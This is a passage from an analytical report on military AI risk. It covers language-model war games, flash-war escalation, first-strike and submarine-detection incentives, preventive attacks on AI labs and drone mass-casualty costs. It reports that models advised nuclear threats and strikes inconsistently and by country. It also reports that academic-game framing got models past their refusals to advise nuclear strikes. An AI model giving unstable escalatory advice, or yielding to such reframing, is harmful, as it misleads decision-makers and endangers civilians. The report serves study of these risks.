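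Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's games, and how rarely it recommended nuclear use here suggests that the form of the test matters a great deal, although a rate per answer will always look lower than a rate per game.

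The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A president's staff might ask the software only once and never learn that the answer can change.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Across the eight models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea but only about 10 per cent of the advice to the United States. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, an earlier CSIS test of general foreign policy, found that models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The two tests used different questions, and Jensen and colleagues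 point out that some differences between countries may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, a change of country can triple the rate of nuclear threats and strikes, so it is too crude to say only that a model favours escalation.

These studies can't establish whether models have become more or less likely to escalate since 2023, because the games changed along with the models. Even the newest study tested models at least a generation older than those on sale in December 2026. There is better evidence that users can alter a model's behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used Rivera and colleagues' design and substantially reduced escalation with two simple interventions that required no technical changes to the models. This is encouraging if a ministry is careful, but a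 careless or desperate one could just as easily make a model escalate more.

### From a game to a war

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gains territory, and a side wins if its lead is large enough. Nuclear combat weakens both armies, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. A country can therefore win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, unless the other side does the same that turn.

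Some of the briefings also encourage escalation. The briefing for the first-strike scenario states that whoever attacks first will probably survive and dominate, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The one for the alliance scenario states that backing down will drive away allies. A model that then refuses to make concessions may simply be acting on its briefing.

Payne answers the charge that his setting primed the models to act out the Cold War. He argues that a recognisable setting lets them draw on what they know, and that each model kept its distinctive style whichever country it played. If the setting had determined the outcome, he says, the three models would have behaved alike. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, which supports his argument by showing that the game doesn't force anyone to use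 nuclear weapons. But differences between the models can't show that the general level of violence is realistic, because the setting could have made all of them more violent and still left them different from one another.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a different result from a looser game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players set their own aims and described their own moves in a border crisis. They avoided war, and did so again when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear war.

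League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause much of the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the text that models learn from, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit that they had only a few runs of each version and that their game differed from Payne's in two ways. They propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying its objectives and its available moves separately. That would be cheap and would do more to settle the cause than another tournament between rival models.

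The danger remains despite this result, because real governments have objectives. If a president asks software how to win a territorial dispute by Friday, that request resembles the version of the game that went nuclear. The same model might give calmer advice to a president who asked how to avoid a war without losing the territory.

Small changes in presentation also affect how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where only their own country had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some models also recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. These results are evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed attitude to nuclear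 war that a game can reveal.

People also answer differently when nothing is at stake, as in a war game. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers. Yet no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. If people's hypothetical answers are a poor guide to what leaders do, models' answers may be no better. Payne cautions that luck may partly explain the restraint since 1945.

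It would help to know what experienced officials would do in the same games, but neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne collected human answers. Jensen and colleagues did not partly because experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need a great many of them. Without a baseline, an 8 per cent rate of nuclear threats is hard to interpret, since it would be alarming if officials chose them 1 per cent of the time but reassuring if they chose them 20 per cent.

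### What advice does to the people who receive it

Most of these games have the model play the leader, but Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In practice they would advise, so their effect on a war depends on whether a leader follows advice that human advisers would not have given. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use in 2 per cent of consultations, and a leader who would otherwise not have used nuclear weapons follows one in 1,000 of those recommendations. The model would then cause nuclear use in one of every 50,000 consultations. This result depends as much on how often leaders follow such recommendations, which nobody knows, as on how often the model makes them.

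Experiments with people give a few hints. *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and the players' strategies changed little with the rival's level of AI. The games did not test how players respond to advice from AI.

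People also resist machine advice more than concerns about automation bias suggest. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study that found strong evidence of aversion to military algorithms, especially when an attack might cause heavy collateral damage. Showing people the reasons for a recommendation reduced that aversion and made them consider the advice more carefully. At West Point, 236 cadets identified targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the general public's. If people are most sceptical when the stakes are highest, a model's tendency towards nuclear threats would do less harm. However, these findings may not hold in a nuclear crisis, because none of the people studied had to decide in ten minutes whether their country was under attack.

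AI advice could also calm a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that AI might challenge leaders' assumptions and slow their decisions, though it might also reinforce groupthink or make them lose the initiative. A model whose advice always covered what the other side might fear would be useful, but in most of these games nobody requested such advice.

### Flash war

A "flash war" would be a military version of the 2010 Flash Crash, with automated weapons in place of trading programs. It could happen without any AI advice. Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the safeguards that regulators have built into markets.

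In a simple model of escalation, two automated forces face each other, and one fires a shot with a strength of 1, perhaps by mistake. The forces then take turns responding, each time with an attack 10 per cent stronger than the last. This can happen even if neither side wants a bigger war, for example if both forces are trying to match each attack exactly but overestimate its strength by 10 per cent.

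After *n* replies, the latest attack has a strength of 1.1ⁿ. That is only 2.6 after ten replies, but 304 after 60. If each reply takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches that level in ten minutes. Other rules give very different results:

| Rule | Strength of the latest attack after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Both sides reply after 10 seconds, 10 per cent more strongly | 304 |
| Both sides wait five minutes before each reply | 1.2 |
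| Both sides reply after 10 seconds, but never above a strength of 3 | 3 |
| Only one side has that cap | 3 to 3.3 |
| One side replies 20 per cent more weakly than it was hit | 0.02 |

With five minutes between replies, the exchange keeps growing and reaches 304 after five hours, unless somebody uses the time to call a halt. A cap stops the growth, though the two sides may go on exchanging attacks at the capped level.

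One side can also end the spiral alone. If one force answers each attack with one *a* times as strong, and the other does the same with *b*, every pair of replies multiplies the violence by *ab*. The exchange grows when *ab* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. If one force answers at 0.8 and its rival at 1.1, *ab* is 0.88 and the fighting dies out. Until then, the restrained side takes harder blows than it gives, which its generals may find difficult to accept.

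Real forces run out of missiles, and destroying the enemy's launchers weakens its next reply. Fast software also matters less when the weapons are slow, because a missile that needs 25 minutes to reach its target leaves people time to think. No known war has started as a flash war, but one is most plausible in cyberspace, between drones at close range, or with lasers and other weapons that hit almost at once.

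Such an exchange would also have to spread before it could threaten civilisation. A specialist workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concluded that escalation depends on damage and casualties rather than on whether a weapon uses AI. On that view, a hundred drones shooting each other down over the sea might cause less alarm than one human pilot bombing a city. The workshop also thought that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception, which is how the extra 10 per cent could enter the model. With people still in charge of nuclear launch, a flash war could leave leaders in a conventional war they hadn't chosen, but they would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

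### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast. An early version had already worked during the crash, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a key contract for five seconds at the worst moment. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

Several writers want similar safeguards for armed forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes safeguards for military AI modelled on the trading pauses that stock exchanges adopted for individual shares. The Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk. Defense One (2015) argued that a person in the decision process can act as a "human circuit breaker", though this works only if the machines wait for that person to decide.

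The comparison with markets fails at an important point, because no authority can stop two hostile armies the way an exchange can stop everyone trading through its computers. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). And when shares fall far enough, somebody usually wants to buy them, whereas an army under heavy attack has no such reason to de-escalate.

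A country can still build a delay into its own weapons, but the effect depends on the length of the delay, whether its rival also waits, and what exceptions are allowed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. In the ten-second spiral above, an extra five seconds on both sides would cut the result after ten minutes from 304 to about 45. If only American weapons waited, it would be about 97. Five seconds is also too short for anyone to check much. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts some time-critical defences, which are among the systems most likely to respond to an attack at machine speed.

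An enemy who learns what triggers a complete pause could also set it off deliberately and then attack. A limit on the type of response would be harder to exploit. Software might be allowed to shoot down incoming drones as fast as it can, but need an officer's approval before striking the base that launched them. The force could then keep defending itself without its software striking the other side's territory and provoking an automated response.

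## Whether AI gives a reason to strike first

Military AI could also cause a war even if it works as intended. If software could find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, a government might hope to destroy them all and escape retaliation, and the rival might attack first for fear of losing them. A government might also attack another country's AI laboratories to stop them from building something it could not defend against. In each case leaders would start the war deliberately, so better warning systems would not necessarily prevent it.

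### Finding submarines

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to do several difficult things at once. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, it must stop the victim from launching on warning and also find and destroy the victim's missile submarines.

Submarines are usually the hardest targets in a first strike. They stay hidden for weeks in huge patrol areas, mostly by being quiet. Navies search for them with passive sonar, underwater microphones that pick up the sound of engines and propellers. AI can help distinguish a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of waves, whales and merchant ships. Other proposed ways to find submarines include satellites and quantum sensors, which can measure very small magnetic changes.

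Forecasts about these technologies differ. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent* (2020) describes a model in which the oceans are likely to be transparent by the 2050s, but calls the model inherently subjective. The engineer David Stupples writes that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese researchers want to build a self-learning network that would scan the ocean in real time and adapt to evasion.

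The newest assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is more reassuring. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. He concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Stefanick (2025) argues that geography and ocean physics make submarines hard to track at sea, so over time new sensors and underwater drones are more likely to protect them than threaten them.

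A rough calculation shows why an incremental improvement may not be enough. If a sensor can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, covering a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres takes about 64,000 sensors. If AI doubles the range, each sensor covers four times the area, but the attacker still needs about 16,000 sensors. The task is much easier near a port or a narrow strait, where submarines have to pass through a small area.

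Sanchez's conclusion is about the near term, while the Australian forecast extends to the 2050s, so both could be right. The oceans might become transparent within the next 30 years, but the evidence isn't strong enough to assume they will.

### Ten submarines

Even very good detection might not be good enough. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is the single-submarine chance multiplied by itself ten times:

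| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |

A single surviving missile submarine could make a first strike a disaster for the attacker. An American one carries up to 20 missiles, typically with four or five warheads each, so it could fire about 90 warheads. If most of them hit cities, they could kill tens of millions of people.

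However, the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. All ten might share a mechanical fault that makes the same noise, or a spy might steal the whole fleet's patrol plan. If a method finds either every submarine or none, a 95 per cent chance of finding each one is also a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten. If at most one submarine can escape, the chance of finding all ten falls to 50 per cent. A 95 per cent chance for each submarine could therefore mean anything from 50 to 95 per cent for the fleet, and the attacker would have no safe way to find out which figure was right.

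The number of submarines matters too. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol and has no other kind of nuclear weapon. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine would miss at least one in a fleet of ten about 40 per cent of the time, but would miss Britain's single submarine only 5 per cent of the time.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on large trucks, which they can move around and hide in tunnels or forests. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* considers several ways to find the trucks, including radar satellites, optical satellites, ground sensors, intercepted signals and drones. AI can search the resulting data far faster than people can.

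Finding a launcher once is of little use if it then drives away. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres by the time a missile arrives half an hour later. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes about 70 warheads. A hundred launchers would take 7,000, nearly twice the American stockpile. If the delay falls to ten minutes, each launcher takes about eight warheads, and a hundred take 800. Real launchers need suitable roads, which makes the attacker's task easier, but hills, tunnels and decoys make it harder. The greatest danger would come from AI that could follow every launcher continuously and redirect weapons in flight.

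James Fearon doubts that this is achievable. His chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) draws on work by RAND's Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from so many sensors into a reliable picture, because the necessary information is missing and the defender can keep adding decoys.

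In the war with Iran, the United States faced a related problem. American drones circled over Iran trying to find hidden missiles and drones before crews could fire them, as AI Frontiers describes. The United States used AI-assisted targeting and struck thousands of targets, yet Iran could still hit American forces months later. The comparison is imperfect because small drones are easier to hide than nuclear missiles. But the United States could search for months and try again after each failure, while a disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed almost completely within minutes.

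### Missile defence

A missile defence that couldn't stop a full attack might still weaken deterrence if it could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. If ten warheads remain and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, at least one gets through about 65 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, the defence would need a success rate of about 99 per cent against each warhead.

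AI might help missile defence by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors faster. It can do little to increase the number of interceptors or shorten the time they need to reach their targets. An American Physical Society panel concluded in 2025 that many of the hard problems of defending the United States against even a limited missile attack would probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

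Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably or partly orbit the Earth would complicate the defender's calculations, and cheap decoys would require many more of them. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He says Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences.

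### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could try to stop the launch order from reaching the missiles instead of attacking the missiles themselves. Fearon argues that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. A cyberattack that damaged the weapons might have a longer effect.

States can defend themselves by keeping their command systems physically separate from other networks and by giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses them twice, no computer can decipher the messages. An enemy can still jam the signal or bribe an officer. As a further safeguard, Britain keeps handwritten letters locked in its submarines, telling each commander what to do if an attack destroys the government.

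The public evidence is thinner here than on submarines, because a state that discovered a way into a rival's command system would keep it secret. That secrecy could also affect a crisis. Fearon suggests that leaders who suspect a hidden intrusion will trust their own forces less and hesitate to start a war. Rendall and colleagues fear that a country might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

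### Fearon's objection

These points are part of a broader argument that AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended largely on the size of its army and economy, or on its allies. Fearon points out that North Korea is now quite safe from invasion despite its tiny economy, because its enemies can't be sure of destroying all its nuclear weapons. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. Even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not change this.

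A disarming strike would also depend on thousands of steps, many involving ordinary machinery, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An AI could run millions of simulations, but each would rely on its designers' guesses about the enemy. Even without advanced AI, the defender could add decoys, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons on the seabed. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

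The point about testing is persuasive because it applies however capable the software is. A leader would have to risk the country's cities on a forecast that nobody could check. The argument about countermeasures is weaker because countermeasures take time. A navy can need a decade or more to build a new submarine, so a sudden advance in detection could leave its existing submarines vulnerable in the meantime. Fearon accepts that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation, and that some countermeasures would create new dangers.

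Superintelligence makes the argument harder to settle. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had already argued that if superintelligence may have any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to try to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary, and racing to build it first makes little sense. The gorilla comparison is a reason for humility about what superintelligence could do, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike would work and can't be used to estimate the probability that one would.

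### The fear of a disarming strike

A country might act on the fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike were impossible. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can really do. AI Frontiers cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. That belief contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

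The danger is greatest in a crisis. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 units of value if its enemy strikes first, 90 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither side attacks. Striking first reduces its expected loss only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90 per cent. If its leaders come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made a first strike more effective, so that they would lose only 40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to expect an attack, which brings both closer to their thresholds.

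Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, but he sees reciprocal fear in an intense crisis as a more plausible danger and can't rule it out. The Cold War record would be less reassuring if AI made each side less confident that its submarines would survive.

### What frightened states might do

A state that fears losing its weapons can try to launch them before an attack arrives. This policy, called launch on warning, protects missiles in fixed silos, but it leaves leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. A state that thinks its submarines are no longer safe loses one of its best reasons to wait for confirmation of an attack.

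Rendall and colleagues think weaker states might be tempted to automate retaliation, which addresses the fear that an attack would kill their leaders before they could give an order. By most accounts, even the Soviet "dead hand" left the final step to a small crew in a protected bunker. Leaders could also give submarine or missile commanders advance authority to launch. Each measure makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but also makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch easier.

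Other responses carry less risk of this kind. Quieter submarines, more mobile launchers and better decoys make a disarming strike harder without forcing anyone to decide faster. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would be easier for the United States, with its large submarine fleet, than for a country whose missiles are mostly in silos. Military AI could increase the danger even if it never found a submarine, if governments responded to it by adopting hastier launch plans.

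### Why a state might attack a rival's AI programme

Preventive war means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In this case, the rival's strength would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, or from the superintelligence that might follow it. Some writers believe the first country to have such AI could dominate all the others. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison with the Conquistadors' dominance over the Aztecs.

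Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain how this could lead to war. Other governments might fear that the United States would use such an advantage to destroy them as independent states, and might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that so large an advantage is possible, but other governments could fear it anyway. They could even fear projects with no military purpose, because they may not distinguish a company from the state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated leading players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's success to American state power.

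Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as possible forms of preventive attack. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies and the AI models themselves. Most of these attacks would fall far short of nuclear war. An attack would matter to the argument about mass destruction only if it provoked retaliation that neither side managed to limit.

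### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect an attack. A country has reason to race if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if rival governments understand this and put their own survival first. But a rival that understands this advantage will see the race as a threat to its existence, and may attack before the project succeeds.

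Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack the racing country, and find a problem with each. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either, and the main reason for haste would disappear. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, chip purchases and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but that would require a close contest, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

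Espionage creates a similar problem. A country gains little from racing if rivals can steal its research and keep up. If they can't steal it, they have more reason to use force. Very strict security might also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. These are the values they use for illustration, from one country's point of view:

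| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so even a little trust in the rival would justify it.

The result depends on the low value of 2 for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman justify this value by the dangers of a race, which include war, loss of control over the AI and extreme concentration of power at home. A leader who expected to control the technology might value victory at 9 instead, and would then hold back only if the rival was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If victory were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The two governments therefore have to agree about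 the dangers as well as trust each other.

The argument shows that someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance can't also assume that China or Russia will do nothing while the United States builds it. But a country can have enough reason to race without its rival having enough reason to attack. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage might spend billions on research and still refuse to bomb a nuclear-armed rival, because retaliation could destroy its cities.

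### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that if any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that knowing this would deter every state from trying.

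The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and end with physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states should make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to start a wider war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says the threat behind this plan "just isn't credible" in its present form, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. There is no obvious point at which to attack, since a country could approach superintelligence through many small improvements inside ordinary data centres, without any event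 as visible as a missile launch.

Retaliation in kind may not deter a saboteur either. Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own small AI programme to destroy its opponent's much larger one. To deter an attack, the leading country would have to threaten something worse, which would increase the danger of a wider war. It would also need to know who had attacked, and a well-hidden cyberattack might leave it unsure.

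MAIM is therefore most believable at the lower levels of escalation. States already spy on one another and could disrupt a few training runs. Such interference might delay a programme, but a determined government could repair the damage. The physical strikes that might stop the programme are much harder to threaten credibly.

### Whether leaders would really attack

Nobody has started a war over superintelligence, so forecasts depend on how leaders might think. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction, which would remove the motive for an attack. That doubt may be weakening, and they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a leader can believe that AI will decide economic competition without believing that a rival is months away from unstoppable power.

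Believing that AGI would give a first-mover advantage does seem to affect how people want to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the apparent development of an AGI. Those who held this belief wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This is evidence about advice in an exercise, and a more aggressive response need not mean a military attack. But it suggests that warnings about superintelligence could increase the pressure to act hastily.

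Past relations between nuclear powers suggest that one is unlikely to strike another first over AI. States have bombed nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but those countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that both might still risk war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

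Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the states that have them. Kimball writes that India struck infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, and the war did not become nuclear. Such cases show that a limited attack on a nuclear-armed state need not end in catastrophe, but they may also make later leaders underestimate the risk.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND's most direct work on the subject, Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one first. A likely reason is that a country with AGI would already know that the technology worked, and might have better weapons because of it.

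In the RAND framework, the incentive to strike first depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research found that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs would have to be strong enough to outweigh the fear of nuclear retaliation.

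China might also see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies pay for the early breakthroughs, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to use faster. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy research that China wanted to use.

Taiwan may be a more plausible place for AI competition to contribute to a war. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already have reasons to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. But the dispute over Taiwan began long before it made advanced chips, so it would be a mistake to count the whole risk of a war there as a risk from AI.

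### Reassuring a rival

The United States could reduce the motive for an attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest give two reasons a promise may not be enough. A country that becomes far more powerful may no longer care about the penalties for breaking its word, and its leaders or their aims may change.

Preventing an attack may not require full trust, though. A rival has less reason to attack if it doubts that superintelligence is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance could be enough to keep such a rival from attacking. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance would only have to hold until then.

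In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put more weight on resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Spare data centres and backup power supplies would make a preventive attack less useful without threatening anyone. They would also make it harder for rivals to stop an American bid for dominance, and deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals being able to do that.

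## Mass killing with drones, pathogens and cyberattacks

False alarms, bad advice and first strikes could cause a global catastrophe because they could set off nuclear weapons. Some writers fear that military AI could also kill on that scale without nuclear weapons. Small drones could hunt people in huge numbers, AI could help a government develop a new disease, and cyberattacks could cut off power and water to cities.

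### What 40 million dollars might buy

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people and kill them with small explosive charges. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, later estimated what such an attack would cost. He considers some autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill a great many people, whereas killing more people with rifles or tanks takes more soldiers.

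Maas and colleagues report his figures. Each drone costs $100 and half of them kill someone, so each death takes $200 worth of drones. He doubles that to $400 to cover delivery, which brings the cost of 100,000 deaths to $40 million. By comparison, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million.

The estimate is easy to scale up, and it is very sensitive to the share of drones that succeed. Aguirre's assumption is in the top row:

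| Drones that kill someone | For 1 million deaths | For 820 million deaths (a tenth of humanity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 million drones, $400 million | 1.6 billion drones, $330 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 10 million drones, $2 billion | 8.2 billion drones, $1.6 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million drones, $20 billion | 82 billion drones, $16 trillion |

On Aguirre's assumptions, a rich state could afford even the larger attack, which would kill about ten times as many people as the Second World War. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is more than four times the attack's $330 billion cost, so if the scenario is unrealistic, it is for some reason other than cost.

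### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and had no radio link to them after launch. Software in one drone chose its target, most likely some propane tanks. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives this account, based on a New York Times investigation. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that these were the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

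The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, who have a reason to publicise Russian atrocities, but it includes hardware. The drones had cameras but no antenna for contacting an operator. Investigators also recovered a small computer containing pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its products, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

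So a drone can now choose a target in a city by itself, using a computer that students can buy. But this one was looking for propane tanks, and it killed three people because it failed to steer round a building. That falls far short of recognising people and hunting them down. The computer alone costs at least $249, more than twice Aguirre's price for a whole drone.

A pilot still chooses the target for most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, and software steers for the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes of this kind had increased tenfold since the start of the year. An army with a million such drones might need only new software to let them choose targets too, so the number of autonomous weapons today is a poor guide to how many there could be in five years.

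### How many drones the factories make

In 2023 Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones to cause a global catastrophe. They cited a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next ten years. Consumers bought far more, about five million in 2020 alone, so a drone attack large enough to cause a global catastrophe seemed possible only if civilian factories switched to making weapons.

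The war in Ukraine has made those figures obsolete. Most of the drones in the table below are small FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

| Country | Cautious figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million in 2025, 5 to 6 million in 2026 | 10 million a year |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million a year | 7.3 million planned for 2026 |
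| China | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian | Nearly a billion armed drones a year, if civilian factories switched |
| United States | Fewer than 3,000 delivered under one Pentagon programme by mid-2026 | Just under 200,000 by February 2027 |

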